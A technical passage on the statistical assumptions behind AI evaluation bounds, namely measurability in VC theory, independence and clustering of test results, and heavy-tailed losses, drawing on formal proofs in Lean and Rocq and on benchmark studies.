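Blumer and colleagues did include the measurability condition, calling a class "well-behaved" if the sets of samples used in their proof are measurable. They gave the details in an appendix and described the requirement as "benign". Their proof assumed that a fixed rule determines the correct labels. Many modern treatments also allow random labels, so the same input can appear with either label, and Krapp and Wirth found no systematic account of what the theorem requires in that setting.

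They supplied one. Their version of "well-behaved" requires the set of correctly labelled examples to be measurable for each hypothesis, and both U and V to be measurable for all sample sizes above some minimum. They also record where the proof uses each condition. Deriving a small U from finite VC dimension requires both U and V to be measurable. Showing that a rule which minimizes training error then succeeds requires only U to be measurable. The converse, that a learnable class has finite VC dimension, requires neither to be measurable.

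The set of samples on which a learner does well may be non-measurable, so Krapp and Wirth's definition of learning requires only that this set contain a measurable subset of probability at least 1 − δ.

Most classes used in practice meet the condition. Krapp and Wirth prove learnability for a family that includes neural networks for binary classification with standard activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid.

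### A weaker condition, and a class that needs it

Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows in Lean that the proof works under weaker requirements than those Krapp and Wirth describe as minimal when some hypothesis in the class labels everything correctly. In that case, the proof needs only the probability of the one-sided event that some hypothesis's error on T exceeds its error on S by at least ε/2.

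Krapp and Wirth's condition, in the form Gupta uses for comparison, makes the bad event a Borel set, meaning a set that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Gupta requires only that the event be null-measurable, meaning that it differs from a Borel set by a set of probability zero, which is enough to give it a probability.

Null-measurability is also easy to obtain. It holds when each hypothesis has a parameter θ and the label is a measurable function of θ and the input together. The triples (θ, S, T) for which the hypothesis with parameter θ has a large gap then form a Borel set, because checking a triple involves only a finite sum. The bad event is the set of pairs (S, T) that appear in such a triple for some θ, so it is a projection of a Borel set. Such projections, called analytic sets, need not be Borel, but a classical theorem shows that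 they are always null-measurable. Ben-David's class does not meet this condition, because "x comes before r" is not a measurable function of r and x together.

Gupta separates the two conditions using a set A of real numbers that is analytic but not Borel. Such sets exist without any special axioms. The class contains the rule that labels everything 0 and, for each number a in A, the rule that labels a as 1 and everything else 0. Its VC dimension is 1, since no rule labels more than one number as 1.

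Let the correct label be 0 everywhere, and take one training example x and one fresh example y. The rule for a is wrong only at a, so it is right on x and wrong on y exactly when y = a and x ≠ a. The bad event, in which some rule does this, therefore occurs exactly when y belongs to A and differs from x.

When x is fixed at a number outside A, the values of y that trigger the bad event are exactly the members of A. Every such slice of a Borel set is Borel, and A is not, so the bad event is not Borel. It still has a probability because it is analytic. When the examples come from a continuous distribution, x and y almost never coincide, so the event's probability equals the probability of drawing a member of A.

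The same argument works for larger samples if every example but one is held at a number outside A. If only Borel sets count as measurable, the argument also shows that the two-sided gap V is not measurable, so the class fails Krapp and Wirth's condition. But their framework lets the user choose the measurable sets, and this class would meet the condition if A were added to them.

Gupta acknowledges that the facts about analytic sets are classical and that earlier conditions by Pollard and Dudley had a similar effect. The new contributions are the exact place of the condition in the proof and the class that separates the condition from its Borel version. Using Lean helped Gupta find that place. Once the bad event was only null-measurable, the lemmas for averaging over Borel sets no longer applied, and Gupta had to rework that part of the proof. The result doesn't cover random labels, so it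 doesn't replace Krapp and Wirth's theorem.

### Decision stumps

Even a simple learning theorem took work to prove formally. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a one-dimensional version of an example that opens several textbooks. A blood test returns a number, and patients whose reading is at or below an unknown threshold t have a disease. The learner estimates t as the highest reading among the training patients who have the disease. This estimate can't exceed t, so the classifier errs only on patients whose readings fall between the estimate and t.

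The usual proof uses an interval ending at t that contains exactly probability ε. If any training patient falls in the interval, the error is at most ε. The probability that all n patients fall outside it is (1 − ε)^n.

But an interval ending at t with probability exactly ε may not exist. Suppose the reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability, t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Every interval ending at t then has probability 0 or 0.5, never 0.25. Two well-known textbooks make this mistake, and so implicitly assume that the distribution is continuous. Tassarotti and colleagues repair the proof by choosing the left endpoint so that the interval has probability at least ε when it includes that endpoint and at most ε when it doesn't. The theorem still holds, and Blumer and colleagues had already defined the endpoint correctly in their 1989 paper.

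About a quarter of the formalization consists of proofs that sets and functions are measurable. One problem was that a learner returns a function, and there is no standard way to say which sets of functions are measurable. Tassarotti and colleagues instead made the learner return the threshold, which is a number.

Their printed theorem has a small error that the Lean version avoids. The printed version requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1 examples. For ε = δ = 0.05, this allows 58 examples, but 0.95^58 is about 5.1%, slightly over the 5% limit. In the Lean code, a list with index n holds n + 1 examples, so the checked theorem requires 59.

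### Continuous parameters

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalized a bound that also covers numerical losses. The Rademacher complexity R of a class measures how well its functions can match random noise. To compute it, attach a random sign to each of n examples, find the function whose values correlate best with the signs, and average that correlation over signs and samples. If every function lies between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

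largest gap ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

The proof uses the same double-sample argument, followed by McDiarmid's inequality. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes, because Mathlib can be used to show that a supremum over countably many measurable functions is measurable. They then extended it to continuous parameters by replacing the full parameter space with a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point, just as fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number. The replacement is valid if the largest gap over the subset equals the largest gap over the whole space.

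Making that step rigorous took four conditions:

- The parameter space is separable, meaning that such a countable subset exists.
- For each input, the function's value changes continuously with the parameter.
- One bound b covers all the functions.
- The space is first-countable, a technical condition that lets sequences detect continuity.

The last two conditions ensure that the population average also changes continuously. Ordinary spaces of real-valued weights are separable and first-countable, so in practice the user only has to check continuity and the bound. Sonoda and colleagues could not find the full set of conditions stated in a standard text, although they call it routine in applications.

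The conditions as stated require continuity, which excludes some familiar cases such as the threshold filters, because a pass/fail score jumps when a threshold crosses an example. These filters are measurable for other reasons, and Gupta's condition easily covers them.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, give a longer list of hypotheses for Dudley's entropy integral, a standard way to bound the largest of infinitely many random quantities. Let X_t be a random quantity for each point t in a set s. The bound assumes that the quantities are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that the difference between two of them has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a spread of at most σ times the distance between the points. Let N(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover s. Then

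average of the largest X_t ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε

According to Zhang and colleagues, textbooks typically leave some hypotheses out, for instance by "skipping integrability or hiding the constant". Besides the sub-Gaussian assumption, the main hypotheses of the Lean theorem are these:

| Hypothesis | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| X_t is always 0 at some point of s | Adding 100 to every X_t raises the left side by 100 and leaves the right side unchanged |
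| No two points of s are more than D apart | The integral stops too soon |
| Each X_t is measurable | X_t may have no average |
| X_t varies continuously with t | The largest X_t may not be measurable |
| Finitely many balls of any given radius cover s | The Lean definition sets ln N(ε) to 0 when no finite cover exists |
| The integral is finite | Lean converts an infinite integral to the number 0 |
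| Exponentials of the differences have finite averages | Lean gives a missing average the value 0, so the sub-Gaussian condition could hold by default |

The conditions on finite covers, the finite integral and the exponentials are needed because of how Lean handles infinite or undefined quantities. On paper, an infinite right-hand side makes the bound useless but still true, and the sub-Gaussian assumption already implies that the exponentials have finite averages. So a textbook can skip integrability here without affecting the result. Continuity matters more, because the proof uses it to pass from a countable set of points to all of s.

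### Models stored on a computer

None of this affects the evaluator with 1,000 prompts and one fixed model, since there is no union over hypotheses. It doesn't affect finite or countable classes either. Every model stored in finite precision belongs to a finite class, because a fixed number of 16-bit weights can take only finitely many values. Language models also avoid the problem because prompts are finite strings of symbols. There are only countably many such strings, so every set of samples has a probability, whatever the hypothesis class.

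Ben-David's example also becomes harmless on a computer, where a finite grid of numbers replaces the interval. Suppose the grid is put in any order and the same learner trains on 99 examples drawn uniformly from it. The learner's error is the share of grid points that come after all its training examples in that order. This averages at most 1%, compared with 100% on the full interval.

The natural objection is that people state learning theorems over continuous parameters because counting models gives weak bounds. For a finite class of N models and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the models show that true error exceeds observed error by at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. A classifier with 1,000 16-bit weights needs about 555,000 examples to bring this limit down to 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. A model with 7 billion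 such weights needs about 3.9 trillion. Bounds based on geometry can be far tighter. For linear scores, where the inputs and the weight vector each have length at most 1, Sonoda and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the average score on the sample is then within about 0.044 of the population average at 95% confidence, for any number of weights.

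A developer can often have both advantages, because the stored weight vectors are a finite subset of the continuous ones. The 1/√n bound therefore applies to them, and no measurability problem arises because there are finitely many. In practice, measurability is probably the least worrying condition behind a safety guarantee, and none of these projects found a bound for a real AI system that fails because of it.

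A theorem about all real-valued weights still needs the measurability condition in its statement, or later authors will cite the theorem without it. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) has an appendix that supplies measurability assumptions for two results it had cited without them. A network running in 16-bit arithmetic rounds its results, so it doesn't compute exactly the function that its formula describes. A developer who relies on finite precision to avoid the measurability condition therefore has to check that a complexity bound proved for the formula also holds for the program.

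## Independence between test results

The bound for a clean run of 1,000 prompts requires independent results, and several popular AI test sets don't supply them.

Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Three or more events are independent if this product rule holds for every group of two or more of them. Test scores are independent if the rule holds whenever each event concerns a different score.

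### Weaker conditions that resemble independence

- Pairwise independence requires the product rule only for two events at a time. Toss two fair coins. Let A be "the first lands heads", B "the second lands heads" and C "the two match". Any two of these events are independent. But A and B together force C, so all three happen with probability 1/4, where independence would give 1/8.
- Zero correlation requires only that the average of a product equal the product of the averages. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². Their correlation is zero, although X completely determines Y. Two pass/fail results with zero correlation are always independent of each other, so this gap only matters for numerical scores.
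- Conditional independence holds once some further fact is known. A bag contains one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Pick a coin at random and toss it twice. For someone who knows which coin it is, the tosses are independent. For anyone else, two heads have probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 under independence.

Pairwise independence gives a weaker bound than full independence. In *Concentration Inequalities*, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, Karayel and Tan (2026) prove that the variance of a sum of pairwise independent terms equals the sum of their variances. They also prove Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to limit how often it falls far below its average. Together, these results imply that the chance of no failures in n tests is at most (1 − p)/(1 − p + np), where p is the chance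 that any one test fails. Setting this bound to 5% gives p = 19/(n + 19), or about 1.9% for 1,000 tests, compared with 0.30% under full independence.

### The step in Hoeffding's proof

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be scores between 0 and 1, and let Yᵢ be the amount by which score i falls short of its own average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the shortfalls add up to at least nt. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

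P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(s(Y₁ + … + Yₙ))]

where E stands for the average. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the proof then splits the average of that product:

E[e^(sY₁) · … · e^(sYₙ)] = E[e^(sY₁)] · … · E[e^(sYₙ)]

This equality is the only step that uses independence. Each factor on the right is at most e^(s²/8), because each score lies in an interval of length 1. The bound is then exp(−snt + ns²/8), and choosing s = 4t minimizes it, giving exp(−2nt²).

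If the n scores are all copies of one score, as with one prompt and its 999 paraphrases, the average on the left becomes E[e^(snY₁)]. This is at most e^(s²n²/8), and the best choice of s gives a bound of exp(−2t²), the same as for a single score, however large n is.

The proof allows the scores to have different distributions. An evaluator can therefore mix easy and hard prompts in fixed proportions, and the inequality applies to the average over that mixture.

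Louart and Tan (2026), in *Sharp concentration inequality for the sum of random variables*, derived a bound that holds however the scores depend on each other. It uses expected shortfall, a measure from finance that averages over the worst outcomes. The expected shortfall of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. If all the scores have the same distribution, the expected shortfall of their average is therefore at most that of one score, but it need not shrink as n grows. Louart and Tan also prove that their bound is asymptotically the best possible, so an evaluator who wants a larger test to give a tighter bound has to assume something about the dependence.

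### Independence in formal statements

In *Formalizing concentration inequalities in Rocq*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2025) proved the splitting step as a separate lemma, `expectation_product`. They wanted to certify election audits, which check a sample of paper ballots against the announced result. The lemma assumes that each variable has a finite average, but independence is built into the probability space rather than stated as a hypothesis. The lemma takes its average over a product of n copies of one space, and each variable depends only on its own copy. Notes from LLM4Rocq, another project for the proof assistant Rocq, describe a similar lemma as "a tautology of products".

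The formal statement of such a theorem includes independence, but expresses it through a product measure instead of a hypothesis that uses the word "independent." An evaluator who applies the theorem therefore has to recognize the symbol for that measure and ask whether the test really consisted of n separate draws.

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of the data. Suppose that changing the ith input alone never changes f by more than cᵢ. If the inputs are independent, then

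P(f − E[f] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

For an average of scores between 0 and 1, each cᵢ is 1/n, and the bound becomes Hoeffding's.

In Lean, Sonoda and colleagues state independence as an explicit hypothesis of McDiarmid's inequality, because the inputs may have different distributions. For training samples they use a product space instead, which keeps later theorems shorter. They then had to prove that samples from the product space meet this hypothesis, because they could not find the result in Mathlib. Any textbook would take it for granted. Karayel and Tan give McDiarmid's inequality in both forms.

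The limits cᵢ do not remove the need for independence, because they constrain only the function f, not the data. Suppose the data are 1,000 copies of one fair coin toss and f is the share of heads. Changing one input to f while holding the others fixed still changes f by only 1/1,000. But f is always 0 or 1, so it exceeds its average by 1/2 half the time. For independent tosses, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of such a deviation by e^(−500).

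### The Bloom filter formula

A well-known formula for Bloom filters has an error at this step. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items a program has stored. It has m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions, each of which assigns every item a position that behaves like a random one. To store an item, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To check an item, it answers "yes" if the bits at that item's k positions are all 1. The program never misses a stored item, but it gives a false positive for an item that was not stored if other items have set all k of its bits.

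The standard calculation starts with a single bit. Storing n items involves kn random positions, and a given bit escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn). It is therefore 1 with probability

b = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^(kn)

A false positive requires k bits to be 1, so the formula puts its probability at b^k.

The value of b is correct, but the last step is not. The k positions are independent, but the bits at those positions belong to the same array, so finding a 1 at the first suggests that the array is fuller than usual and makes a 1 at the second more likely. As with the coin from the bag, the checks are independent only once we know how full the array is. If w of the m bits are set, the chance of a false positive is (w/m)^k. The true rate is the average of (w/m)^k over all the arrays that could arise, whereas the formula averages w/m first and then takes the kth power.

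Bose, Guo and colleagues (2004), in *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters*, give a small counterexample with two bits, two hash functions and one stored item. Half the time, both hash functions pick the same bit for the stored item, so only one bit is set and a new item passes with probability 1/4. Otherwise both bits are set, and every new item passes. The actual false-positive rate is therefore (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8, while the formula gives (3/4)² = 9/16.

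Bose and colleagues (2008) proved that the true false-positive rate is higher than b^k whenever there are at least two hash functions. An engineer who sized a filter with this formula would therefore always get more false positives than planned, though the difference is negligible for large filters with few hash functions. Two earlier researchers had noticed rates slightly above the formula's prediction in their databases and blamed poor random numbers.

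Christensen, Roginsky and Jimeno (2010), in *A new analysis of the false positive rate of a Bloom filter*, found that Bose and colleagues' correction also contained a mistake. The definition of one term in the exact formula has the wrong sign, so the formula gives 3/8 instead of 5/8 for the two-bit example. Christensen and colleagues also found that the error can be significant for filters of about 32 bits. One scheme for detecting loops in computer networks puts filters this small in packet headers, and they think its published analysis is probably wrong.

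Gopinathan and Sergey (2020), in *Certifying Certainty and Uncertainty in Approximate Membership Query Structures*, gave the first machine-checked proof of the exact false-positive rate, using Coq (now called Rocq). The value of b carried over as a lemma, but to prove the rate they had to count the ways in which the positions of the stored items can overlap. Their theorem assumes that the filter starts empty, that the stored items are all different, and that none of the items has been hashed before. It also models each hash function as a perfect source of random positions, which real hash functions only approximate.

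People had already found and corrected the error by hand, and the formalization confirmed their correction. The original argument would have failed in Coq because the bits can't be proved independent. Adding independence as a hypothesis would have made the theorem true, but it wouldn't apply to any filter with two or more hash functions, because none satisfies that hypothesis.

### How dependence enters an AI evaluation

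Published versions of Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities state independence openly, so an evaluator who applies them to dependent results violates a written condition.

Independence depends on how the evaluator draws the prompts, not on how similar the prompts look. Even if a log of a million user prompts contains thousands of near-copies, an evaluator who draws 1,000 entries one at a time, each at random from the whole log, gets independent results, because no draw affects another. Results become dependent when one draw brings in several prompts, or when earlier results influence which prompts come next.

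Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists reading tests such as DROP, RACE and SQuAD, which ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. A safety team that writes 100 attack templates and fills each with 10 harmful requests also creates groups of related prompts.

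Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. They are independent given the model's failure rate on that prompt, but nobody knows that rate. Miller therefore warns against pooling all the answers as if each came from a new question. Extra answers reduce the randomness in the model's replies but not in the choice of questions. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, the same reduction as asking three times as many questions once each.

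A shared judge can hide failures even when the test results are independent. Suppose one language model grades all 1,000 answers. It catches 60% of harmful answers and always misses the rest, perhaps because they hide instructions inside a story. If the prompts are independent and the judge grades each answer separately, the verdicts are independent too. But if the judge flags nothing, that limits only the rate of harmful answers it can catch. If that rate is at most 0.30%, the failure rate is at most 0.30%/0.6, or 0.50%. An evaluator needs the 60% figure to make this adjustment, and more prompts won't reveal it, because the judge makes the same mistakes on every batch. Estimating it takes a separate set of harmful answers that people have labelled.

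Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%, but if all three miss the same answers, the vote still misses 10%.

### The design effect

Suppose n results come in groups of m. All results have the same variance σ², any two in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. The variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair, an identity that Karayel and Tan also prove. Each result has m − 1 partners in its group, so the variance of the total is

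nσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would estimate the average equally well.

If the 1,000 prompts form 100 groups of 10, and the answers within each group always agree, then ρ = 1, the design effect is 10, and the evaluator effectively has 100 results. The 95% bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.30% to 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%.

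| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.63% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.95% |

The bounds for correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 are approximate, because the chance of a clean run depends on more than the correlation ρ. If each group is equally likely to have answers that all agree or answers that are independent, the correlation is 0.5, but the exact bound is only about 0.55%. The table's 1.63% is close to the worst case for that correlation, so it is conservative.

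But if every answer in a run is harmless, the data contain no information about ρ, because they look the same whether the groups matter a great deal or not at all. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other tests or assume it is 1.

### Clustered standard errors

When scores do vary, an evaluator can estimate the effect of the groups from the data. The standard error measures how far an average score typically lies from the true average. Miller's clustered version adds a term for pairs in the same group:

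SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors for the company's models on three tests. The effective sample sizes in the last column follow from the ratio of the two.

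| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. MGSM's questions come in groups of 10, like the regrouped prompts, so its design effect of about 3.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 within groups. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

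These measurements date from 2024 and concern accuracy, so they are a poor guide to how harmful answers cluster in newer models. In 2026, *evalci* still relied on Miller's threefold figure and attributed it to sampling the same question repeatedly, but the figure comes from DROP, where the questions share passages.

Dependence can also make comparisons between models more precise. Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so subtracting their scores question by question cancels part of that shared variation. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

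### Bounds for whole groups

A confidence interval based on a clustered standard error relies on a large-sample approximation, which can be very inaccurate when failures are rare. If no test fails, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. An evaluator who wants a guarantee can instead count each cluster of results as one result.

A group is bad if it contains at least one harmful answer. If the evaluator draws 100 groups independently and none is bad, the exact bound on the share of bad groups is 2.95%. When groups are of equal size, the failure rate of single answers cannot exceed the share of bad groups, so it is also at most 2.95%. Both bounds hold however the answers within a group depend on each other. If one of the 100 groups is bad, the bound rises to about 4.7%, whether that group contains one harmful answer or ten.

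When groups differ in size, the failure rate can exceed the share of bad groups, because the bad groups may be the large ones. The evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing groups with probability proportional to their size and testing one random prompt from each.

Hoeffding's inequality works in the same way if the evaluator applies it to the 100 group averages, but the margin at 95% confidence grows from 3.9 to 12.2 percentage points. McDiarmid's inequality also allows each input to be a whole group, which extends the method to other functions of the data.

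To get back to 0.30%, the evaluator needs a much larger test, with about 1,000 clean groups, or 10,000 prompts at 10 per group. Testing one prompt from each of 1,000 groups would give the same bound on the failure rate with a tenth as many answers. The other nine prompts per group are useful for finding failures, and they support a stronger claim, that few templates produce any harmful answer in ten attempts.

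Clustering also increases the number of questions needed to compare two models. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, if the question-by-question difference between the models has a variance of 1/9. The test would need about 3,400 questions if those differences clustered as strongly as the MGSM scores.

All of these bounds still assume that the groups are independent. Suppose the 100 templates came from 20 people, who each wrote five based on one idea. The evaluator then has 20 independent groups, and the bound after a run with no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%.

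## Bounded scores, rare large losses and small samples

Hoeffding's inequality also requires every score to lie between two known limits, such as 0 and 1. Pass/fail results always meet this requirement, but the money a failure costs or the hours a task takes may have no upper limit. A few huge values can then make up most of the true average even if none of them appear in the test.

### Four conditions on large values

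A loss here is any quantity an evaluator wants to keep small. Four conditions, each weaker than the one before it, limit how often a loss can be very large.

- A loss is bounded if it always lies between two fixed numbers. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality needs this.
- A loss is sub-Gaussian if its deviation X from the mean satisfies E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(ct²/2) for some number c and every t. Large deviations are then about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance c. The normal distribution itself is sub-Gaussian but not bounded.
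- A loss has finite variance if its squared distance from the mean has a finite average. Cantelli's inequality and the central limit theorem need this. The waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate has finite variance but is not sub-Gaussian.
- A loss is integrable if its average is finite. The law of large numbers needs this. If the chance of losing more than x dollars is x^(−1.5) for every x above 1, the average loss is $3 but the variance is infinite. If the chance is 1/x, even the average is infinite.

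Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* contains a more general form of Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent deviations with the same sub-Gaussian parameter c, the chance that their sum reaches ε is at most exp(−ε²/(2nc)). Scores between 0 and 1 have c = 1/4, so the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by at least t is at most the familiar exp(−2nt²).

To get a margin from any of these inequalities, the evaluator has to put in a number: the two limits, c or the variance.

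### A loss of one million dollars

Suppose each use of a system has a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is $1,000 per use. A test of 1,000 independent uses has a 37% chance of including no losses, however large the rare loss is. In that case, the evaluator sees an average loss of zero and a variance of zero.

The bound that such a test puts on the average loss depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the exact bound of 0.30% on the rate of losses limits the average loss to about $3,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound of $38,700. If the evaluator knows only that the variance is at most a billion (in squared dollars), Cantelli's inequality gives about $4,400. If the evaluator knows only that the average is finite, the test gives no upper bound on it.

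The test can't supply the missing number. The largest loss in a clean run is zero, and so is the sample variance.

### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no cleverer method would help. Their theorem applies to any family of distributions with three properties, which Chen (2023) lists in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and a mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a test of the claim that the mean is zero wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time for every member with mean zero. Then the test also rejects the claim at most 5% of the time for every other member, however far the mean is from zero, so it detects a nonzero mean no better than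 ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

Chen's notes are about losses that can't be negative. Without further restrictions, no useful upper confidence bound exists for the average of such losses. The argument relies on a huge loss so rare that the sample is unlikely to include it. Suppose a procedure turns 1,000 observed losses into an upper bound on the average, and the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution.

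1. Start with a system that never causes a loss. Change it so that, once in 10 million uses, it loses $10 trillion. Its average loss is now $1 million.
2. A sample of 1,000 uses of the changed system contains the new loss at most once in 10,000 samples. All other samples look exactly like samples from the harmless system.
3. For the changed system, the procedure must report at least $1 million in at least 95% of samples. It must therefore report at least $1 million in at least 94.99% of samples from the harmless system.
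4. Make the hidden loss rarer and larger. The 0.01% gap shrinks towards zero, and any other amount can take the place of $1 million. So for the harmless system the procedure must report infinity at least 95% of the time.

Assuming finite variance does not help, because the family of all distributions with finite variance has the same three properties. Assuming that losses are bounded does not help either if nobody knows the bound. Every distribution with finitely many possible values is bounded, and the family of all such distributions also has the three properties.

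By the central limit theorem, the usual confidence interval becomes accurate as the sample grows, provided the variance is finite. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no single size is enough for every distribution with finite variance. An evaluator can therefore be right to assume finite variance and still have an interval that is badly wrong at n = 1,000.

A chatbot probably won't lose anyone $10 trillion, but this restriction on the tail of the loss distribution comes from knowledge of the system, not from the 1,000 tests. An evaluator who relies on it should state it as a number so that others can dispute it.

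### Averages that Lean sets to zero

Papers often use averages without stating the assumption that they are finite. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, is unusual in acknowledging this omission. The paper studies how much a model's losses reveal about which examples it was trained on, and comes with a Lean formalization. In the appendix, Yueksel writes that the formal statements include "the measurability and integrability conditions that the text leaves implicit". The omission seems harmless here because the paper's losses are bounded.

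Leaving integrability out of a theorem statement has a different effect in Lean than on paper. Every function in Lean must return a value, and the Mathlib library sets an average to 0 when it doesn't exist, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. This convention appears on the library page *Bochner integral*, and Mathlib also uses it for a related integral over vector measures.

If a loss exceeds x dollars with probability 1/x for every x ≥ 1, its average is infinite, but Mathlib defines the integral in such cases to be zero. Anyone can therefore prove in Lean that the average loss is at most $1,000, although that bound holds only for Mathlib's integral and not for the actual average.

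The convention can also make a hypothesis unnecessary. Mathlib contributors originally stated the splitting equality from Hoeffding's proof only for integrable variables. They dropped this requirement in *remove integrability assumption in indep_fun.integral_mul*, because both sides are zero without integrability. Affeldt and colleagues' Rocq version keeps it. The Lean theorem looks stronger in comparison, but the cases it adds only equate zero with zero.

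Elsewhere, authors must add a hypothesis because of the convention. The average of e^(tX) is obviously positive on paper, but the Mathlib page *Moments and moment generating function* proves this only when e^(tX) is integrable. Mathlib's definition of a sub-Gaussian variable, like Zhang and colleagues' theorem, requires integrability as a separate condition from the inequality.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, shows why the separate condition is needed. For every t except 0, the average of e^(tX) is infinite, so Mathlib sets it to 0. That is below e^(ct²/2) for any c, so without the condition a Cauchy variable would count as sub-Gaussian even with c = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality would then bound the chance that X is at least 1 by e^(−50), when the chance is actually 1/4. The general inequality would be false, and Lean would reject any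 proof of it.

Yueksel's formalization defines information so that an infinite value becomes 0, but a separate lemma proves that the information is never infinite, because it is always about a finite number of coin flips. A formal bound on an average loss needs a similar lemma or a hypothesis that the loss is integrable, unless it uses Mathlib's other integral, which is for non-negative functions and can equal infinity.

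### Scores without a natural limit

Scores in an AI evaluation are no longer bounded when they measure how large failures are instead of how often they occur. One mistake by an agent that handles payments could cost more than all its other mistakes together. Task duration has no natural limit either, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps running until someone stops it. A less obvious example is a language model's log loss on a text, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that text. The loss is 6.9 for p = 10^(−3), 691 for p = 10^(−300), and infinite for p = 0.

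An evaluator can make scores bounded by capping them, for example by stopping every task after eight hours or recording every loss above $1 million as $1 million. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the capped average, but the true average can be higher by any amount. A pass/fail question, such as how often the loss exceeds $1 million, is often better. If no loss exceeds $1 million in 1,000 independent uses, the exact bound of 0.30% on that frequency applies, whatever the shape of the tail.

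Even pass/fail results can become unbounded if the evaluator reweights them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular query. Such replies can be very rare. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling.

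One method avoids drawing 10,000 replies per query by sampling from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to cause harm. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average equals the true probability of harm in expectation, but a single weight can be very large.

Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. At each token, the altered copy samples from the original model's distribution with probability α, so one token can multiply the weight by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, a reply of 100 tokens could still have a weight of 2^100, or about 10^30, so they also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. If they switch after 10, no weight can exceed 1,024.

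On their benchmarks, the estimates agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but some estimates are far too small to check this way. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate is 5 × 10^(−12), and the comparison samples contained only 10,000 replies. If the altered copy rarely produces the replies that account for most of the total weight, the estimate will usually be too low, just as most small tests of the system with the million-dollar loss would miss that loss.

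### Pass/fail scores and the normal approximation

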